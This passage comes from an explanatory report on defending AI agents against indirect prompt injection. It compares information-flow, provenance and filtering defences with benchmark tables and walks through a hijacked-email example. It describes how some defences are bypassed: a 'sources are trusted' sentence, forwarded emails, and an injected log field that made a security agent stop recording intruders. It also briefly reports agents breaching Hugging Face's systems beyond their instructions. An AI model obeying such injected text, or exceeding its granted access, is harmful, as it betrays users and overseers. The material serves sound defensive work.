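FIDES, which Costa and colleagues described in *Securing AI agents with information-flow control* (2025), labels data by integrity (whether an untrusted party could have influenced it) and confidentiality (who may see it). When an agent in such a system combines data, the result takes the more cautious label. A summary that draws on a stranger's email therefore counts as untrusted, even if the rest of it came from the company's own files.

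Spotlighting also labels outside text, but it relies on the model to act on the label, whereas CaMeL and FIDES enforce their labels outside the model. A confidentiality label could also have stopped the leak in the Supabase demonstration, because the database's secret tokens would still have been labeled secret when the agent tried to copy them into a customer's ticket.

Labels help only if something reliable attaches them. In *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and colleagues, 2026), the agent reports where it got each argument and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. A hostile message that misleads the agent could also affect this report, so the system combines the reports with patterns from earlier legitimate runs and a list of known values, and uses a second model to judge doubtful calls. On two benchmarks, the system blocked 94.3 percent of the injections that succeeded without it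 and allowed about 95 percent of legitimate runs.

### One email address, from message to blocked call

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) takes its source labels from the email service or other platform rather than from the agent. Platforms already verify who sent a message or which account made a payment, and hostile text can't change those records. ROPE uses them to decide which sources may supply each sensitive argument for the user's particular task.

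Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a document Lily sent and email her the summary. The inbox also contains a stranger's message with an instruction to send the summary to the stranger's address.

1. Before the agent starts, a separate model called the router reads the request and trusted account details, such as the user's contacts. It names Lily's address as a source the user has chosen. Under the default rule for recipients, an address must appear in the request, in the user's own account details or in content from a named source.
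2. The agent reads the inbox. ROPE accepts Lily's message as a source because the email service has verified its sender, and it treats the stranger's message as untrusted. It doesn't read either message to decide this, so the stranger gains nothing by signing as Lily.
3. The agent follows the stranger's instruction and proposes an email to the stranger's address.
4. Ordinary code looks for that address in the accepted sources. It finds no match and blocks the call.

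If the agent then proposes Lily's address, the call can go ahead. When a call has several recipients, each one must pass the check, so the stranger can't add a second address. Rewording the instruction doesn't help the stranger either, because the final check compares only the address.

CaMeL could block the same address in a different way. A program based on the user's request would have no step for sending the summary to a stranger. If the program took the recipient's address from the inbox, the address would carry a record of the message it came from, and a policy could block sending to it.

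ROPE's rule has a gap because it treats a message as a single source. If Lily forwards the stranger's email, the stranger's address appears in a message that Lily really sent, so ROPE would accept the address as hers. Verifying who sent a message doesn't show that the sender wrote, or even noticed, everything in it.

### How many tasks the protection costs

These systems are usually tested on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDojo is a set of tasks in settings such as banking and workplace chat. AgentDyn has 60 tasks, in which agents often have to change their plans after reading something. The table gives results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Each pair of figures shows the result without the defence and then with it.

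| System | Benchmark | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when there was no attack | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 44.3% → 0% | 66.6% → 32.2% | Zhang and Lu |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn | 50.2% → 0% | 45.0% → 0% | Zhang and Lu |
| ROPE | AgentDyn | 49.6% → 0.3% | 46.7% → 36.7% | Ma and colleagues |
| ATrust | AgentDojo | 44.3% → 1.5% | 66.6% → 61.0% | Zhang and Lu |
| ATrust | AgentDyn | 50.2% → 3.6% | 45.0% → 43.3% | Zhang and Lu |

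In *ATrust*, Zhang and Lu (2026) built a system of the same name and tested it against its rivals. A small trained model divides everything the agent reads into passages and keeps those that seem necessary for the user's task, without using labels of origin. Each passage it accepts helps it judge the next one. A verification code from a website can therefore get through, while an instruction to transfer money to a stranger should not.

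On AgentDyn, ATrust's figures work out to one lost task out of 60, too small a difference to mean much. ROPE lost six, with completed tasks falling from 28 to 22, but it gave better protection and held up better when attackers adapted. A model still decides what ATrust accepts, so an attacker can try to persuade it. In the researchers' test, adding a sentence claiming that all the sources were trusted and useful raised attack success against ATrust from 3.6 to 12.1 percent. Ma and colleagues found that repeatedly rewriting the hostile text made almost no difference to ROPE.

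CaMeL stopped every attack in these tests but completed no AgentDyn tasks, partly because its program is fixed and many of the tasks depend on something the agent learns along the way. However, Ma and colleagues also found that CaMeL completed none, not even the 22 tasks in which the user had specified the action and every value. Some of the failures may therefore come from how the researchers set CaMeL up or from the models they used. Neither team included FIDES in its comparison.

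The researchers who measured CaMeL were promoting competing systems, and several of ROPE's authors also helped write AgentDyn and the program that rewrote the attacks. The figures for ROPE and ATrust come from separate experiments in which the undefended agent's results differed slightly, so small differences between them mean little. ROPE protected three other models about as well, with attacks succeeding 0.2 or 0.3 percent of the time, but those models completed between five and twelve fewer of the 60 tasks than they did without it.

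On three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, between 3.7 and 4.6 percent of attacks succeeded against ROPE. Most of ROPE's failures across both benchmarks didn't involve a forbidden destination. In 23 of 51 successful attacks, the agent repeated the attacker's hotel recommendation to the user, so there was no tool call to check. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content to a permitted destination. For example, it put a phishing link in a message to a colleague whom the user had named. ROPE checked the colleague's name but had no rule for the text of the message.

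ROPE's final check uses no model, but a model helps to write its policy. Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the default rules, which the researchers reviewed, and also served as the router. This breaks Mellafe Zuvic's rule that no part of a policy should come from a model. Ma and colleagues can fairly reply that the router never reads outside text, so an attacker can't inject instructions into it, but the router can still make mistakes. With Gemini 3 Flash as the router, the attack success rate on AgentDyn rose to 5.8 percent because that model relaxed many more of the default rules.

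A company can bar the router from relaxing any default rule. In the test, no attacks then succeeded with any router, but with the cheaper routers the agent completed only 15 to 18 percent of tasks. The default rules without a router also stopped every attack, and the agent completed 25 percent of tasks. Letting Opus adapt the rules to each request therefore allowed the agent to complete about seven more tasks out of 60, but it also let a few attacks succeed.

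### When a document is supposed to decide

Sometimes a user wants the agent to take instructions from outside text. In one AgentDyn task, the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email from John about updating a code repository. An agent couldn't do this if it refused to act on anything in an email, but it would be easy to hijack if it acted on every email.

ScopeGate could restrict the agent to listed repositories. This limits the damage from a hostile email, but ScopeGate would treat John's instruction and a stranger's the same way if both used permitted values. A delegated token would correctly identify the user and the agent at every step, even if the agent was following a hostile email.

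CaMeL has to write its program before the agent opens John's email, so the program can't contain John's steps. DRIFT, another defence that plans from the user's request, failed this task for a similar reason. It refused to copy the repository because copying wasn't in the plan.

ROPE completed the task. The user had named John, and the email service could verify which message was his, so values from that message could reach the sensitive arguments. Identity is more useful here than in a delegated token because it shows who wrote the text, not who made the call. But ROPE controls values and doesn't certify the whole sequence of actions, so a stranger's message could still lead the agent to do something unwanted with a repository that John had mentioned.

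These tests provide little evidence of how well any defence handles such requests. Only eight of AgentDyn's tasks leave the action itself to outside text, and none of the four models in Ma and colleagues' tests completed three of them, with or without a defence.

The problem is harder when the document has no author that the platform can verify. In another AgentDyn task, the user asks the agent to download an electricity bill from a website and pay it according to the instructions on the bill. The account number appears only on the bill. ROPE blocks the payment because anyone who could alter the bill could have changed the number. A check on origin can't distinguish the legitimate number from a false one, since both would come from the bill.

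In tests without attacks, ROPE refused a call in 96 of the runs that failed, and in 83 of these the legitimate value came only from text that an attacker could have written. The rule can be relaxed when the user has left the value to such a document, but seven attacks succeeded through arguments that users had delegated in this way.

The other checks don't solve the problem. A strict integrity label would block the payment for the same reason ROPE would. ATrust might allow it, since the account number is necessary for the task, but a false number in the same place would look equally necessary. A delegated token would show that the user's agent requested the payment, which is true whether the account number is correct or false. ScopeGate would refuse the payment unless someone had already put the electricity company's account on the list of permitted payees.

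That list works because the account number on it came from somewhere other than the bill. ROPE has a similar rule for payments to accounts in the user's own records, so a company could allow a supplier's second bill more easily than its first. If the user named the supplier as a source and the supplier signed its bills, ROPE could also accept a new account number from a verified bill.

ROPE's rules for these tasks check who receives a payment but not the amount, because an agent may have to calculate the amount and the result might not appear in any source. An altered bill could therefore make the agent overpay a legitimate supplier. ScopeGate's limit would catch a very large overpayment, and a company could use both checks together.

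For a first payment to an unfamiliar supplier, the agent can ask the user to approve the account number. The user needs to check it against a contract, an earlier paper bill or a number the supplier gives by phone. If the agent shows only the number from the downloaded bill, the user can't tell any better than the agent whether someone has changed it.

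## Whether more resistant models would make this unnecessary

Checks like these take work to write and update, and some stop agents from finishing legitimate tasks. If models reliably ignored instructions in retrieved text, companies could avoid most of that trouble.

### The case for leaving old tools alone

A developer who trains a model to ignore instructions in outsiders' text protects every tool the model can call, including those that nobody maintains. Models have quickly become better at this. The technology site VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic's browser agent had no extra safeguards, attacks on it succeeded in 50.7 percent of attempts with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5 percent with Claude Opus 4.8, a model from May 2026. Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests, gives a figure of 3.7 percent.

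Training can make an agent more resistant to prompt injection without making it less useful. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes PIPETTE, which trains a model to check whether each action serves the user's request. The small model Qwen3-4B completed 64.95 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks after this training, up from 61.86 percent.

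The agent's builder also knows more about the task than the tool's author. A refund function receives only an amount and an account, but the software around the model also has the clerk's request, which the builder can use to help check whether the clerk wanted a refund.

A large company may have hundreds of internal tools, and switching to a better model is usually much cheaper than rewriting them all.

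### How well current models resist

Some tests use a fixed set of attacks, while others use an attacker that learns which texts work. The table shows results for Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic's September 2026 system card. The extra safeguards are detectors that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browsing test, they also include a program that blocks calls that look dangerous.

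| Setting | Attacks | Extra safeguards | Success per attempt | Success over repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks | Fixed set from public competitions | No | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 attempts |
| Coding | Program trained on the test scenarios | No | 56.87% | 38 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts |
| Coding | Program trained on the test scenarios | Yes | 12.80% | 36 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts |
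| Operating a computer through its screen | Program trained on the test scenarios | No | 0.07% | 2 of 14 scenarios within 200 attempts |
| Browsing | Developed against an older model | No | 2.64% | 10 of 110 scenarios within 10 attempts |
| Browsing | Developed against an older model | Yes | 0% | 0 of 110 scenarios within 10 attempts |

The mixed tasks come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which selected 1,804 competition attacks that worked on several models. Gray Swan ran the test, but the benchmark isn't fully independent of the companies it ranks, because staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper describing the competition, along with staff of British and American government institutes (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

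Other models did worse on this benchmark. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 4.8 percent of the time against Opus 5, 9.2 percent against Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24 and 53 percent against most other companies' models. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Anthropic reported that attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 percent of the time with a single attempt and 20.0 percent within 15.

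OpenAI has published less detail. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connections to outside services. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) reports a newer OpenAI figure, which would mean that about one attack in 35 succeeds.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tested newer models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. With five attempts, the attack success rate was 2.4 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 10.0 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5, and 91.4 percent for Grok 4.5. PromptArmor is a security vendor that advertises the benchmark's high success rates, so it had a reason to choose attacks that work. Even so, the results suggest that resistance is not yet standard across models.

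McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta* cites a 2025 study in which most published defences failed against attackers who adapted to them. Defences have improved since, but how well they work still depends heavily on the attacker. Help Net Security reports that off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5 percent of the time against models trained with PIPETTE. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10 percent of 40 especially vulnerable tasks.

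The difference was far larger for Opus 5. In Anthropic's September coding test, Gray Swan's usual attack program succeeded in 2.68 percent of attempts. Gray Swan then trained a version for longer, on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93 percent of attempts against the same model in the same 40 scenarios. A low success rate may therefore reflect only a weak attacker, not a resistant model.

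Anthropic treats the stronger program as a stress test because the program had trained on the scenarios it attacked. A real attacker usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent and risks discovery with each attempt. This is a fair point about a private support desk, but it applies less to an open-source project, whose setup is public. Khan, for example, could rehearse the attack on Cline in a copy of its repository.

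The coding results also show that the model a company chooses may not answer every request. When a safety classifier detects hacking-related material, Anthropic passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64 percent of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, including every one in which an attack succeeded. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous ones. A tool's author therefore can't assume that every call comes from the most resistant model, especially if several teams connect their own agents to the tool. In Mellafe Zuvic's related test, some models never attempted the unauthorised action and others always did.

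The most encouraging result is for browsing, where no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios with all safeguards on. The Decoder covered this result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But if attackers could succeed in 2 percent of such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successes about 7 percent of the time. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to the same article.

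### From one attempt to a thousand

A success rate of 0.1 percent still matters because an attacker can send many tickets or emails for almost no money. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent.

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that ignores a text once will probably ignore it again, and a new wording may amount to the same attempt. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which one attack tool found 7,132 working attacks and another found 4,282. Researchers trained a copy of the same model on each collection, then tried new attacks on both copies. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy failed on 11. The researchers think this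 is partly because attack tools tend to reword a few tricks.

An attack's success also depends on the task. In Anthropic's July test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, about 15 of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed, successes would be expected in about nine scenarios.

As a result, the formula often overestimates the chance of at least one success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate of 4.7 percent for one attempt and 63 percent for 100 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the rate for 100 would have been about 99 percent.

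If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, 1,000 attempts produce one success on average, whether or not they are independent. In the extreme case, where a text works on every agent or on none, there is a 99.9 percent chance that all 1,000 attempts fail and a 0.1 percent chance that they all succeed. A company with many identical agents should worry about the second outcome, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes could mislead every agent that summarises it.

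The odds can also change during an attack. An attacker who learns from each failure becomes more likely to succeed, while a company that notices the attempts can block the sender.

### How often people try

In April 2026, Google published a study of injected instructions on public web pages. According to SecurityWeek, Google searched the Common Crawl web archive for known patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms. Google says there were many false alarms, partly because research papers contain examples of prompt injection.

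Much of what remained was harmless. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* lists pranks, such as telling an agent to tweet like a bird, and helpful guidance, such as reminding readers to check facts. The harmful instructions were meant to manipulate search results, keep agents away from a site's content, steal data such as access keys, or delete files on a user's machine.

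According to the passages in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google found that the injections came mostly from individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking. It saw few signs of the advanced techniques in recent research, and it considered one file-deletion instruction unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but that increase doesn't show how common such pages are.

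The study also covers only part of what agents read. Common Crawl omits pages behind a login and sites that refuse crawlers, and Google left social media for a later study. The study would therefore have missed a customer's support ticket or a pull request in a private Azure DevOps project. A search for known patterns can also miss new ones.

Later reports describe more deliberate attacks. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point describes a company whose agents read its security logs to look for intruders. Attackers put an instruction in a free-text field of their web requests, and an agent stopped recording their activity. Merveille's account is second-hand and the targeted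 company is unnamed, but it shows that even a log can contain an outsider's instructions.

OX Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 22 percent of the MCP servers OX flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile instructions placed in a tool's description). That figure is a share of the flagged servers, not of all MCP servers.

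McKerchar calls the threat "still mostly theory" because the best-known examples are demonstrations, though the unauthorised Cline release reached real users. The evidence shows that people are attempting attacks, but it isn't enough to reliably estimate how many hostile tickets or emails a particular company should expect.

### Who should make the change

People who write about these attacks disagree about who should do most of the work. The parties also have access to different information.

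| Party | Who gives it responsibility | What it can observe | What it usually can't observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anthropic, which calls preventing prompt injection one of its highest priorities | The text the model receives and the model's internal activity | Whether a particular payment is legitimate |
| Agent builder | Marzouk, who blames makers of coding assistants for ignoring the editor underneath | The user's request, the text the agent reads and the calls it proposes | Everything other programs do with the results |
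| Tool author | The NSA and the MCP specification, which call for validation of arguments | The arguments, the account and the tool's own records | The user's request and the text that prompted the call |
| Deploying organisation | McKerchar, who tells security teams to assume that the model will fail | Its network traffic and each agent's tools and credentials | Why an agent made a call that looks routine |

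Microsoft's reply on MarkItDown also left safe use to the people who run the server. The Frontier Model Forum considers security a shared responsibility and says each party's guidance should match what that party controls. It recommends fixed limits outside the model, because hostile text can't override them. But it warns that such limits alone may make agents less useful, and suggests combining them with detectors that estimate whether a text is an attack.

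The case for leaving tools alone is partly right, because the refund function's author can't tell whether a clerk asked for a refund, so that check belongs in the agent. But the agent's builder can't protect the function from another team's agent. A limit in the function applies to every caller and works whether the call came from a hostile ticket, a misunderstanding or an agent's own decision to exceed its instructions. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes an example of the last kind, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 without anyone planting text.

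The cost objection is a good reason not to rewrite every tool, but few people propose that. McKerchar advises companies to start with their three to five most sensitive connections, such as payment systems, and put each behind a small separate program like the refund team's wrapper.

A company can choose which tools to change by estimating the expected loss from each, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate and the average loss per success. A more resistant model reduces the success rate, while a check at the tool limits the loss per success. Suppose the invented shop receives 1,000 hostile tickets a year and each has a 0.1 percent chance of success, so that one succeeds on average. With the old refund function, that ticket could send a large sum to any account, but with the narrower one, the attacker could recover only their own past spending. If the worst result were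 one small discount code, the shop could reasonably rely on the model and leave the tool unchanged.
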